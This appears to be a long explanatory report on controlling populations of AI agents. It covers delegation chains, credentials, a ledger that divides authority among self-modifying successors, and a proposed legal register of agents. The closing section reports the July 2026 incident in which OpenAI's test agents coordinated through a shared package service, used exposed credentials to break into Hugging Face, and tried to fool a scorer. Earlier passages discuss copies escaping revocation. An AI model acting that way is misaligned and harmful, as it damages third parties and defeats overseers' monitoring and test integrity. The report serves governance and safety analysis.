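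### Privacy and central control

A complete chain gives a bank much more information than it needs. It could reveal which company made Maria's assistant, how the assistant divides up her affairs and which other firms' agents it uses. If her agents used the same identifiers everywhere, the bank and the electricity company could compare records and build a profile of her life. Businesses have a similar concern because a chain of agents may reveal their suppliers.

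One way to protect Maria is to disclose less. The June IETF draft includes a format that shows only part of the chain and another that shows only the current actor. But a bank that sees only the current actor can't tell whether that actor is two steps from Maria or twenty, so it can't apply its own depth limit. Disclosing the number of steps without the names would be a sensible compromise.

Bucci and colleagues argue that the names in a delegation chain don't have to be recognisable to everyone who reads it. The bank still checks every delegation, but an agent far down the chain can appear under a label that only its delegator recognises, because each party only has to know whom it delegated to. If something goes wrong, the bank holds Maria responsible, Maria goes to the assistant's maker, and the maker finds out which subagent did it. People usually handle subcontractors this way, and it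 needs no global register of names. However, tracing an action through the chain is slow, and it stops at the first party that refuses to answer, has deleted its logs, or no longer exists, as with an agent that ran for only eight seconds.

Chan and colleagues would instead require IDs only where AI systems could have a large effect, such as in financial transactions or contact with real people. An agent that sorts someone's photographs would not need one. This seems right for privacy, though exempt agents would be missing from any count of the agent population.

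The other objection is that whoever issues the credentials gains power over everyone who needs them. If one authorisation server handles every exchange, its operator can see what each agent is doing and shut out a competitor's agents, and a server failure can stop everyone's agents. Ibrahim and Li's design assumes a central system that all the agents can reach. This is normal within one company, which already controls its employees' accounts, but it would be far more worrying across the whole economy. A legal register of agents would raise the same concern.

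Capability tokens are the best technical answer, since the assistant can narrow its token for a child while the bank is offline. But the bank learns of the child only when the child makes a request, if it ever does. Without a central issuer watching every delegation, a system lacks the early, complete record that a spawn limit would need. Someone also still has to decide which issuers to trust. Bucci and colleagues suggest federations, in which firms that regularly deal with each other agree on common rules. A small developer outside the federation might find that little better than a single gatekeeper.

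### Credentials and weights

All these systems identify a grant of access rather than the weights of the model using it. If the grandchild copies itself, including its key, both copies can present the same credential, and the bank sees one agent making more requests. The bank might notice if the two called from different countries at the same moment, but copies on the same cloud service would look like one program making parallel requests.

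Stronger credentials only partly prevent copies of an agent from using the same identity. NIST recommends tokens that work only with a private key, so that a thief who intercepts the token can't use it, but a copy of the agent that has both can. If a company locks the key inside a security chip that won't release it, a copy on another machine can't use the credential. Two copies on the original machine still can, because the chip identifies the machine rather than the agent.

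An agent's credentials don't identify the model it runs on. A company can replace the model behind its sales agent without changing the agent's name, permissions or sponsor, and a bank that deals with the agent would have no way to know. A thousand agents with identical weights may also have unrelated credentials, so if one turns out to be dangerous, its credentials won't help anyone find the others. Recognising a model from its weights is a separate technical problem.

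The most useful protection may be to keep keys away from agents. Bucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents can keep secrets, because a clever enough prompt might get them to reveal a key. They describe a proposal by their editor, Alan Karp, for a separate program, with no AI in it, that holds the keys, uses them on the agent's behalf and can refuse dangerous requests. Microsoft's design is similar in that the blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identities have none of their own. If agents hold no keys, a model that copied its weights to another server would not have a key there.

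That is worth doing because it would cut an escaped copy off from the services it used before, but it wouldn't stop the copy from running. NIST warns that agents may find credentials that others have left unsecured. A copy using a stolen password would appear in the bank's records as the password's owner, and a copy that never signs in to anything would leave no entry.

Someone running an open-weight model can obtain a genuine credential for it and, if a bank blocks that agent, start another with the same weights and a new name. Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to a car's serial number, which matters little to someone whose car has just been hit and who wants to know who was driving the other one. When an operator is malicious, a credential is useful mainly if it can be traced to a person, which depends on how carefully the issuer checked the identity of whoever requested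 it.

A bank could refuse any agent that has no credential. But an unregistered copy could avoid this check by passing for a human customer, because people sign in with passwords rather than agent credentials.

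## A ledger that divides authority among an agent's descendants

Capability tokens keep no running total of what an agent's descendants spend. Zhu and Wang propose keeping one in a ledger that no agent can edit. Their proposal is meant for self-modifying agents, which rewrite their own code, test the new version and hand over to it, sometimes keeping several versions running at once. They call the transfer of authority from one version to the next "authorisation succession".

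### How 100 units become 200

In their counterexample, an agent has a grant of 100 units and creates two successors that each inherit the full amount, bringing the total to 200. Each successor contains only a harmless code change and passes its own check because it requests nothing the parent lacked. The owner authorised one running process but now has two. After two more rounds of this, eight agents can spend 800 units.

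An agent's successors can combine permissions as well as multiply them. Suppose the parent could send customer records inside the company and public documents outside it. One successor keeps access to the records, and the other keeps permission to send to outside addresses. If they cooperate, they can send customer records out of the company, which nobody authorised.

### The registry, the ledger and the broker

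In this protocol, a generation is one authorised version of an agent. A registry computes each generation's identifier as a hash, or short fingerprint, of information including the root grant it descends from, its parent, its full list of ancestors, a fresh sequence number and a manifest of what the agent consists of. The prototype's manifest has eight fields, including the agent's code, choice of model, memory policy and skills.

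For purposes of authority, each generation has one parent, or none if it starts a new root. An agent can copy useful code from a cousin, but it gets no authority by doing so. Ancestry is therefore a single line back to the root, and the registry can store the whole line with each generation.

The ledger records which generations are active, what each may do, what each has spent and which ancestors somebody has revoked. It enforces two limits. One covers the whole life of a root:

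spent by all generations + still available to active generations ≤ root grant

The other limit caps the total authority that all active generations may hold at once, and it applies even if a person later issues a new root.

Agents must go through a broker to take any protected action, such as making a payment. Before approving a payment, the broker checks that the agent is active, that nobody has revoked any of its ancestors, that the agent may make this kind of payment and that enough budget remains. It makes these checks and deducts the cost in a single transaction. If the agent repeats a request because the first reply got lost, the broker returns the original receipt and doesn't charge twice.

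Unlike the spawn limits in Claude Code or ZeroClaw, the ledger lets an agent write any number of candidate successors and restricts only which of them can act.

### Replacement, forks, revocation and rollback

The table follows a root grant of 100 units through each kind of change. The amounts are illustrative.

| Event | Spent so far | Still available to active agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person grants 100 units to A | 0 | A 100 | 100 |
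| A forks into B and C | 0 | B 60, C 40 | 100 |
| B spends 20 | 20 | B 40, C 40 | 100 |
| D replaces B | 20 | D 40, C 40 | 100 |
| E replaces C | 20 | D 40, E 40 | 100 |
| The operator revokes C | 20 | D 40 | 60 |
| F, which has A's old code, replaces D | 20 | F 40 | 60 |

When D replaces B, B first proposes D as a candidate with no authority. A certifier then approves D, and the ledger reserves B's remaining 40 units. While the reservation lasts, the prototype blocks new spending by B. Finally, the ledger switches B off and D on in one step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both agents able to spend. The certifier must be under different control from whoever proposed the successor, so that an agent can't approve its own successor through a second account.

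A fork divides the parent's remaining authority instead of copying it, so the total doesn't double. If agent A has 100 units, its forks B and C can receive 60 and 40, but a request for 60 and 50 would fail. If A had already spent 25 units, the two shares could total at most 75.

A also stops when it forks, which would be awkward for subagents. A coding agent that starts five helpers usually keeps working to collect their results. Under this protocol, it would have to continue as a sixth child with a new identity and a share of its own budget. The protocol also has no rule for returning units left over when a helper finishes.

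The prototype is even stricter, because it never lets two active agents hold the same permission. B could pay suppliers while C books travel, but they couldn't both pay suppliers. The general model can allow shared permissions by setting how many agents may hold each one. Even so, the protocol seems better suited to an agent that changes every week than to many helpers that each run for a minute.

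Revoking C also stops its descendant E, even though nobody has revoked E or sent it a message. The ledger adds C to a permanent list of revoked ancestors, and before each action the broker checks whether any of the agent's ancestors are on it. If E came back online after a month with a record that still looked valid, its first payment would fail. In Microsoft's directory, by contrast, disabling one agent's identity leaves the others working.

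This also stops any descendants of C that were behaving well. To reinstate E, an independent issuer has to issue a new root grant with fresh evidence. The protocol allows this only when no agent in the population is active, so the operator would have to stop D as well. C's 40 units also stay out of use, so the sum in the table falls to 60.

The last row is a rollback. D has been making mistakes, so the operator restores the code that A was running. The restored code gets a new identity, F, with D as its parent, and F can have at most the 40 units that D had left. A system that revived A itself would also bring back A's original 100 units.

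If the operator revokes D before making F its child, F can't be added under D, because it would have a revoked ancestor. The operator then needs a new root to restore code that everybody trusts. Someone who has just discovered a misbehaving agent will probably revoke it before thinking about how to replace it, so the operator's instructions should explain this in advance.

### What the theorems guarantee

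Zhu and Wang prove six theorems. The most general is that the two limits hold after every change the ledger accepts, and that every protected action belongs to exactly one generation, which was active at the time and acted within its own share. The other five correspond to particular failures. The last column of the table gives the assumption that seems most likely to fail in practice.

| Failure | Guarantee | Assumption to worry about |
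|---|---|---|
| Each child gets the whole budget | The children's shares never exceed what the parent had left, however many forks follow | The ledger makes each change all at once |
| A revoked agent's descendants keep working | No descendant, at any depth, gets a new protected action accepted | The registry has recorded every parent |
| Old and new versions both act | At no point are both authorised | Every protected action goes through the broker |
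| Old code regains its old budget | A restored version cannot use its earlier identity, approval or grant | Nobody can restore the ledger itself to an earlier state |
| An agent approves its own successor | Activation always needs a record from outside the agent's control | The ledger knows who really controls each certifier |

The proofs apply to any number of agents and any depth of descent, which no set of tests could cover. The guarantees hold only if a company meets all ten assumptions.

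The assumption about describing actions may be the hardest to meet. To stop the two successors from leaking customer records, the broker has to know that the text one of them is about to send came from the other's records. But a model can summarise what it has read in new words. *L3M*, which describes an Amazon team's harness with a similar approach to authority, points out that once a model has transformed information, its output no longer carries any label showing where it came from. The broker may therefore lack the information it needs to prevent the leak, even though the theorem is sound.

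The protocol also puts safety ahead of keeping agents running, so the broker refuses an action if it can't reach the ledger. That is the right choice for payments, but a ledger failure would stop every agent that depends on it, and whoever runs the ledger could stop them deliberately.

### What 32 test cases can show

To test a prototype, Zhu and Wang wrote 32 cases and decided in advance that 14 of the changes should be allowed and 18 refused. Twenty-four cases come from changing each of six parts of an agent, such as its code or memory policy, in four ways. Two of these ways are safe, one would give the agent extra authority and one weakens the checks on it. The other eight cases cover replacement, new roots and the failures described above.

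They ran every case through two interfaces, one that calls the ledger directly and one that sends it messages. All 64 runs produced the correct decision, and a separately written checker accepted all 64 traces. They then altered a security-relevant fact in each of 28 traces and recalculated the outer hashes so that the files would look intact, and the checker rejected all 28.

They also killed the program at 16 different points while it was saving a replacement. It recovered to the complete old state 12 times and to the complete new state four times. It never restarted with both agents active or with neither active.

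These results are good, but they are weaker evidence than the totals might suggest. Both interfaces use the same ledger, so the second 32 runs mainly test whether messages reach it correctly. Zhu and Wang chose both the cases and the expected answers. The 28 alterations weren't a random sample of everything an attacker might try, and even if they had been, a checker that misses about 10% of such attempts could still have caught all 28. The tests show that the prototype does what its designers intended in situations they thought of. Zhu and Wang report exact counts and don't estimate how it would perform elsewhere.

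The comparison with simpler rules should be read the same way. Accepting every change scores 14 out of 32, and refusing every change scores 18. Checking each successor against its parent, the rule that allowed the doubling, scores 29. It looks nearly as good as the full protocol because only three of the 32 cases depend on siblings or ancestors, but an attacker would need only one such case.

Two further tests used public software for self-modifying agents. OurArk treats an agent's code, prompts and tools as a versioned body that can produce descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code. In each test, one descendant restarted as a new process and took over from its predecessor. The broker then refused the predecessor's request to act.

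The OurArk descendant inherited 176 files, of which 162 had changed. The change to the Darwin Gödel Machine was a single edit that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves and applied with its editing tool. They didn't run its full self-improvement cycle, which needs outside model services and network access. They also replayed the 32 cases around each descendant, and every decision was correct, but those 64 replays cover only two descendants. In both tests the ledger ran alongside the software, so nobody has yet shown it governing a population of agents that is actually evolving.

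### Payments that finish late

A correctly divided budget can still be overspent if a payment takes too long. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator that may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment but gets no reply, so the controlling software treats A as dead and refunds its allowance, which B then spends. A's original payment then goes through, and the agents have made three payments on a budget for two.

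The proposed remedy is to keep A's unit charged until the payment service proves what happened. A timeout doesn't count as proof, and if proof never arrives, the ledger writes the unit off. The agents may therefore spend less than their owner allowed, but never more. An unreliable payment service could freeze a large part of the budget this way.

For the same reason, an agent that is cut off from the network can safely use only the units it was given for itself before it disconnected. If two disconnected agents shared one last unit, both could spend it.

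This paper is a companion to the first, so it doesn't independently confirm that work. But others have found the underlying problem in practice, and Zhu and Wang cite a catalogue of 63 cases in which production agents overran their budgets. They credit earlier systems with the basic rule that children's budgets must fit within the parent's.

### Lending authority instead of dividing it

In *L3M*, the parent keeps running and lends part of its budget to its children, which suits subagents much better. The three settings for spawning are off (no children), drive (children that end when the call that started them ends) and persist (children that may outlast it). A parent set to drive can give five parts of a repair to its children and wait for the results, but it can't leave anything running afterwards. Drive would be enough for most coding work, and it would prevent a shadow population of forgotten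 helpers.

If a parent requests too wide a grant for a child, the harness refuses the request rather than trimming it. A refusal is easier to notice than a child that starts with less than it needs.

The budget, which the Amazon team calls fuel, is a number of calls to the model. A parent with 100 calls might lend 30 to each of two children and keep 40. A request to lend 50 more would then fail. When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent, and retiring a parent also retires all its descendants.

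The harness is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so the proofs apply to checks in the code that runs. If a later change to the code breaks a proved property, the program doesn't build. Lean has checked proofs that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's at the moment of spawning and that no agent can issue a grant to itself.

Extending the first result to a whole family tree was harder, because even the root's direct children can have access outside the root's stored grant. A child may legitimately receive access to its parent's own work, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. The proved version therefore allows for what each ancestor adds to the root's stored grant. It doesn't guarantee that a descendant stays within every ancestor's grant, because a grandparent can later give a grandchild something the parent lacks. It also doesn't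 cover changes a human makes to grants after the start.

The budget proof is narrower. It shows that when a parent lends to a single batch of children, their limits plus what the parent keeps total no more than the parent's limit, as with 30, 30 and 40. Nobody has yet proved that the total stays right through a long run of loans and returns, and the late payment shows how a return can go wrong. The proofs also apply only to individual checks, and the team argues for the safety of the whole harness in prose, without a formal proof.

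In a third design, a parent and all its descendants share one undivided budget. *FactGate* (2026) uses such a budget to limit how much data a family of agents can learn. If a parent and child request the same fact, it counts once. A human has to approve each child's grant, so the size of the family depends on approvals. Sharing the budget prevents units from sitting unused with a child that doesn't need them, but a child that requests too much can use up the budget for the whole family.

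All three designs start the sum at a root, so a person who issues two separate grants creates two budgets, and the sums under each will still be correct.

### Actions the broker never sees

Zhu and Wang's guarantees cover only actions that pass through the broker. If an agent can also pay with a stray company card number, the ledger doesn't record the payment and its total is wrong. A company would have to find and close every such route before it could rely on the total.

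Closing off the ways around a list of approved tools makes agents less capable. The most useful of these is a shell, and *L3M* treats an unsandboxed shell as outside its protection. The Amazon team tested agents with and without a shell on 37 tasks from a benchmark of command-line work. Agents scored 41.7% with a sandboxed shell and no review of its use, and 27.0% with only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had bounded in advance. Many companies would find it hard to give up about a third of an agent's successes for a guarantee about the rest. Claude Code, with all its permission checks turned off, scored 59.5%, though part of its lead exists because nobody has tuned the new harness.

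The first prototype also doesn't authenticate callers. It checks that a certifier's name belongs to a different controller from the proposer's, but not that the request comes from that certifier. Anyone who could send it commands could approve a successor by giving the right name. The theorem against self-approval assumes that this can't happen. Existing identity systems could probably supply the missing signatures, but the published tests don't include them.

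Both papers are preprints from autumn 2026, so other researchers have had little time to look for mistakes. Neither design does anything about a copy that runs elsewhere and never sends the broker a request.

### Whether a generation cap is still needed

Conserving authority limits the number of agents that can act. If units are indivisible and every active agent needs at least one, a grant of 100 can support no more than 100 agents at a time. *L3M* has no depth cap, but as long as the accounts stay correct, a root with 100 model calls could never support the 156 agents in a tree with five children per parent and three levels below the root. Candidates without any authority don't count towards this limit.

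The total risk can grow even when the total budget doesn't because, as *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* points out, each agent with authority adds another opportunity for an irreversible failure. If ten agents share a budget of 100 units and each has an independent 1% chance of deleting something important, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. The paper proposes conserving the probability of harm as well as the budget, so an owner who accepts a total risk of 5% could activate five agents at 1% each. Each agent's risk estimate has to remain valid after the parent selects that agent, because the candidate with the best test result out of many may simply have been lucky.

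None of this limits the number of generations. One agent can replace another forever, passing on whatever budget remains. Suppose the company puts its weekly coding agent under Zhu and Wang's ledger. After a year, the 52nd successor can spend no more than the original agent could. But if each handover carries the same 1% risk as before of losing the instruction to ask before deleting files, the chance that this successor still has it is 59%, with or without the ledger. The broker can limit how many files the agent deletes, but it can't make the agent ask first.

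Zhu and Wang don't claim otherwise, and they treat an agent's alignment as a separate problem. Their prototype might not detect the change. Its manifest covers the memory policy but not the contents of the memory, so an agent could rewrite its own notes for a year and still count as the same generation. The manifest includes prompts only if the operator adds a field for them.

The certifier is the best substitute for a cap, because it examines every successor before the successor can act. The protection depends on how good that examination is, since the ledger stores a fingerprint of the evidence but does not check the evidence itself. A certifier that compares each version only with last week's could miss a slow change, or a failure like Cadotte's that appears only after two inherited changes. Comparing each version with the tested original would be safer and would provide much of the protection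 of a cap.

Adding a cap to the ledger would take one more check, since every generation already has a complete list of its ancestors. But the length of that list measures how often authority has been transferred, not how much the agent has changed. If the company restores the tested original in week 30, the ledger counts it as another generation, although the drift is gone. If a person issues a new root for the most heavily altered version, the count restarts. A cap would work better if it counted from the last fully tested version, and the certifier is the party that could record which version that was.

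## A legal register that must approve each new agent

Zhu and Wang's ledger keeps an agent's descendants within its budget, but it doesn't establish whether the agent had any right to create them. The common law has long had a rule on this for human agents. An agent in the legal sense is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and an agent may not pass the job on without the principal's authority. The rule, which lawyers still quote in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate cannot delegate), protects the principal's choice of whom to trust. If you hire a broker to sell your house because you value her judgement, she can't send someone else to negotiate, though she can have an assistant post the letters.

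Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, says a human agent can normally appoint a subagent in two situations. The first is when the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. The second is an emergency in which the agent can't reach the principal and somebody has to protect the principal's interests. Kolt asks when an AI agent should be able to appoint subagents, whether it should be able to hire people, and whether a subagent should report to the human at the top or only to the agent that created it. He thinks lawyers could perhaps adapt the old rule, but doubts that it can answer all these questions.

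Both exceptions are hard to apply to AI agents. People disagree about whether an AI agent believes anything, and an agent that could spawn in an emergency would itself decide what counts as one. The law also holds a human agent responsible to the principal for a subagent's conduct. An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so some person has to take on that responsibility.

### What goes on the register

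*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and six co-authors, attempts to turn the delegation rule into software. Strictly, the rule doesn't cover AI agents, because the law doesn't treat them as agents. But its purpose may matter even more for them, since they can create subagents faster than any principal could review. The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would give every agent that does anything consequential an entry on a legal register, linked to a person or company responsible for it. A government could run the register itself or accredit an independent body to do so.

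Each new agent gets two documents. A Genesis Contract, like a birth certificate, records who created the agent and with what authority. A mandate, similar to an employment contract, sets out what the agent may do. Clauses in ordinary legal language have matching versions that software can apply. A program called the "legal interlock" checks each significant act against these documents before the agent carries it out.

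When a registered agent creates another, the child gets its own documents and an entry beneath its parent's. The register therefore records each agent's lineage back to a legally responsible person.

Legislation would set minimum requirements for each class of agent, and the company running the agent would add its own replication policy. The checkpoint would then apply that policy, without the registrar judging whether the new agent is a good idea. A company could write a lax policy and still comply, so a lot depends on how demanding the legal minimum is, which Blycha and colleagues leave to legislators.

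Two companies have a commercial interest in this design. Nooriam developed and manages the protocols for registering agents and checking their authority. LexChip has filed provisional patent applications for a way to enforce legal rules on a device's own hardware, which the architecture uses for robots and drones. The companies made a joint submission to an Australian parliamentary committee on AI in September 2026, and the paper cites it to support its case for a register. Blycha and colleagues are also helping to build what they recommend governments adopt, since they plan to write the protocols' detailed specifications.

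### One request to create an agent

Suppose a storm cancels hundreds of flights and a travel company has to rebook 1,200 customers. Its booking agent tries to create one child agent for each customer. Months earlier, the operations manager approved the replication policy below. Its clauses follow those in *Law at the Speed of AI*, but the values are invented.

| Clause | What the travel company wrote |
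|---|---|
| Purpose | Rebooking customers after a cancellation |
| Number | At most 1,500 children |
| Depth | Children may not create children |
| Hosts | The company's account with one cloud provider |
| Spending | £600 per child and £500,000 for all of them together |
| Expiry | 24 hours |
| Further approval | The operations manager decides any request to use another host |

The booking agent asks to create a child agent to help a customer stranded in Lisbon. The checkpoint holds the request and compares it with each clause. The request meets them all, so the software creates the child's documents, adds its entry to the register and issues a credential that expires in 24 hours. The child can start work only after these steps, with permissions no wider than its parent's. The company shuts it down once the customer has a new flight.

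A separate mandate covering the whole family of agents sets the overall ceiling of £500,000. Without it, 1,200 child agents could spend £720,000 between them. Zhu and Wang's ledger prevents spending from multiplying in this way.

One child agent is rebooking a party of nine and requests permission to create a helper. The depth clause forbids this, so the checkpoint rejects the request without anyone at the company having to review it.

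Then the cloud provider runs short of capacity, and the booking agent asks to run 300 child agents with a different provider. The checkpoint passes the request to the operations manager with an exact description of the act and the chain of authority behind it. If she approves, the checkpoint carries out only that act and records her name. The agent can't suppress the request or bypass her.

An agent can never approve a request from its own child, because that would return the decision to the family of agents whose behaviour the manager is supposed to check.

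Every child can send the manager requests, so a growing family could easily overwhelm her. If one child in ten needs a decision, she has 120 to make, which is two hours' work at a minute each. The policy limits the rate of requests from each child and from the whole family, and the family's limit doesn't rise as it adds children. When requests exceed that limit, the checkpoint either narrows what the family may do or suspends further replication until she has caught up.

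This is the best idea in the proposal. The spawn limits in Codex and Claude Code don't depend on how busy the human is, even though human attention usually runs out before computing power. But if many child agents hit the same fault and all ask for help, the company could lose the ability to create agents when it needs them most.

### Approval in advance

If the manager had to approve every child agent herself, at one minute each, 1,200 approvals would take 20 hours. The last customers would spend the night at the airport, and she would have stopped reading the requests long before the end. Blycha and colleagues cite a warning in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* that decision fatigue can make human review reflexive. Kolt, borrowing from three other legal scholars, objects more fundamentally that it makes little sense to rely on people to monitor systems designed to outperform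 them.

Under the architecture, the manager instead exercises her judgement once, when she approves the policy. Blycha and colleagues compare her to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. Even if a trade goes through while the investor is asleep, it is fair to treat the trade as the investor's decision. Employers have long managed large workforces similarly, by giving staff authority within defined limits.

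This could satisfy a demand for explicit human consent, such as the one in the Beijing statement, depending on the policy's terms. A document that a named person approves is explicit, and it fits the common-law rule because the principal has consented in words before the subagent exists. Unlike a ticked box, it can also set a number, a purpose and a budget. It still wouldn't meet a literal reading of the statement's demand for human "assistance".

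But the manager can only consent to what she thought of, and anything the policy leaves out is unrestricted. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this with an example from Kolt, in which an agent uses dubious practices to make an online business profitable. A spending ceiling and a list of approved trading partners would not stop it from misleading customers about prices. In the storm, the 1,200 child agents could each stay within £600 and together buy every remaining seat out of Lisbon, including seats that other companies' customers needed more urgently.

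The manager's involvement may also shrink over time. The architecture would include software that learns from her decisions. It could learn to refuse requests or narrow permissions on her behalf, but not to approve anything. However, if she always approves a certain kind of request, the software can propose adding it to the policy. Once she approves that change, she never sees such a request again. This would save her a lot of work, but she may have stopped thinking about these requests long before the software proposes the change.

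Advance approval should count as explicit consent if the policy sets a number, a purpose and an expiry date that its author could reasonably have pictured. A signed policy allowing "as many agents as needed for any business purpose" would show very little consent, so the legal minimum would need to rule it out.

### Where a company's own limits stop working

The travel company can limit its own agents without a national register. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent in the system. Several organisations may put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them can control the whole system. Or agents may interact with unknown parties over public infrastructure that nobody governs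 centrally.

A population cap and a spending limit work well while the travel company's agents run in its own account, because the company can enforce both by itself. They are less useful once those agents enter a booking marketplace shared with competitors. If a storm leads 50 travel companies to send 1,200 agents each, the marketplace has 60,000 agents to serve, although no company has exceeded its cap. The marketplace could set a limit for everyone, but only if its members agreed to one, and on the open internet there may be nobody to set it.

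The Gradient Institute's researchers make no policy recommendations. For each risk, they identify who can act, or describe the gap if nobody can. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, one such gap is that no party has the standing to issue and revoke agents' identities across an open population. The register is meant to fill this gap.

For now, a company's own caps are more practical than the register. The travel company could impose them today, but the register is of little use until hotels, airlines and banks check it.

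### Why anyone would register

The main incentive to register is that businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that some banks already do something similar, blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised.

When a child agent tries to book a room, the hotel's software would check that the child's credential leads back through the booking agent to the travel company. The hotel could check against a stored, signed copy of the register, so it wouldn't have to contact the registrar each time. An unregistered child would have no such chain, and the hotel could refuse its booking. A hotel can adopt this rule on its own.

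In return, the hotel would know who owes it money. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Blycha and colleagues point out that disputes can also arise when a customer's agent agrees to something and the customer then denies having authorised it. A recorded mandate would help settle such a dispute.

The strength of this incentive depends on the business. Banks already have to identify their customers, so they lose little by identifying their customers' agents too. But a hotel with empty rooms has good reason to take an unregistered agent's money, and if it refuses, a competitor may accept. Governments might therefore have to make registration compulsory, or reward it. Kevin Werbach's scheme, which the paper discusses, would give certain legal protections to those who deploy registered agents.

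Revocation also depends on other businesses refusing revoked agents. If the travel company discovers that its booking agent is making bad bookings, it can revoke the agent, which also cancels the credentials of all 1,200 children without contacting each one. But a hotel that hasn't learned of the revocation could keep accepting those credentials until they expire, which may be almost a day later. Credentials that lasted only 15 minutes would reduce the delay, but each child would need 96 of them a day, or 115,200 for all 1,200.

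The company may have to pay for bookings made during the delay. At common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with that agent in good faith, without knowing that the authority has ended. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an English case from 1879, in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority but he was still bound to a trader who did not know of it. A contract between the company and the hotel could make an entry on the register count as notice. Legislation would be needed to make an entry count as notice to businesses with no such contract.

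### Copies outside the register

Blycha and colleagues concede that "none of these mechanisms prevents an open-weight model from being replicated" onto outside hardware. Revoking the original agent doesn't affect such a copy, because the copy never held a credential derived from the original. Registered businesses can only refuse to deal with the copy.

A policy can make a company liable for any unregistered copies its agents create, which gives the company a strong reason to guard its model and monitor its agents. The policy has no effect on somebody who downloads an open-weight model and never registers anything.

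The paper argues that a register reduces harm across an economy in proportion to the share of agents on it. This seems too optimistic, because the people most willing to register are the ones least likely to cause trouble. If 95% of agents were registered, the other 5% would include most of the agents that somebody wanted to hide, and could account for much more than 5% of the harm.

How much refusal hurts a copy also depends on how many businesses it needs. A copy that sells its work needs a steady supply of customers, so widespread refusal would hurt it badly. A copy looking for a computer to run on needs only one willing host. If 38 of 40 cloud companies insisted on registration, it could still use either of the other two. A copy that has broken into somebody's computer doesn't need a host's permission.

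### Cost, privacy and borders

Registering every child agent could be expensive. If a million companies each created 1,000 agents a day, the registers would add a billion entries a day, or more than 11,000 a second. Most of those agents would do something trivial and disappear within minutes. In one place, the paper limits registration to agents engaged in "consequential activity", but its replication rules require an entry for every child. Exempting helpers that never deal with anyone outside the company would remove most of the burden, and the company could limit those helpers itself. Companies would also have to pay lawyers to draft and review the policies, which large companies can afford much more easily than small ones.

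A register that links every agent to a person could also be used for surveillance. To prevent this, the public entries would contain no names, prices or contract terms, and people could search them only by agent. The details would stay with the parties to each deal. But the registrar would know who is behind each entry and would disclose it whenever national law required. An official ruling could also cause an agent to be revoked, and the registrar could refuse to register anything more for a person whose agents had been revoked. In a country with weak courts, a government could use these powers to shut its critics out of any business that accepts only registered agents. An independent registrar would help only where the government respects that independence.

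Each country would run its own register, with a common format so that a bank in one country could check an agent from another. Blycha and colleagues compare this to the registration of ships. But shipowners often register their vessels in whichever country has the most convenient rules. Somebody with a dangerous agent could do the same, and banks would have to decide which countries' registers to trust.

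Few countries are close to having such a register. No existing digital identity scheme covers AI agents, though a draft law in Vietnam would extend electronic identity to software. The European Union requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems, but the paper notes that this probably leaves out most agents, and registration doesn't control what a system does once it is running. In the United States, part of a June 2026 executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new AI models. Blycha and colleagues reply that their register covers agents in use, not the development of models, and that companies could adopt it by contract without a new law.

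### No results yet

Nobody has published evidence that the architecture reduces harm. A simulation under way at a supercomputing facility compares agents governed by the architecture with agents under existing controls. Blycha and colleagues will report the results in a separate paper. They haven't yet published measurements of how much the checkpoint would slow agents down.

According to the paper, the architecture is designed to prevent some failures, including unauthorised subagents, "by construction" among registered agents. The paper acknowledges that this is a claim about the design, which still needs a formal specification and a proof that authority never grows as it passes down a chain. Zhu and Wang's ledger and Amazon's harness already have proofs about how authority passes from parent to child. The checkpoint is also a weak point, because if somebody tampered with it, it could forge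 or suppress its own records. A business on the other side of a deal might notice the mismatch afterwards, but an agent's purely internal actions involve no other party who could notice.

The simulation's results will depend heavily on how many unregistered agents it includes and how many businesses agree to refuse them. It should also include companies that simply cap the number of their own agents. If those companies did nearly as well, the expense of registering every child agent would be hard to justify.

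## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other developers publish. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face could in principle have used a register of agents to find out whose they were, but the agents got in with other people's credentials, and OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that the agents were its own.

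Most of the detail comes from two reports dated 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI chose the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, and could redact anything non-public. The account of how OpenAI traced the attack to itself therefore comes only from OpenAI.

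### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had one task and its own sandbox, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. All the agents fetched software packages from the same service, and some noticed that they could see what others were fetching and began using the service as a message board.

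Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and flaws in the company's software. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, and gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

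OpenAI describes the agents as looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had no such scorer, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

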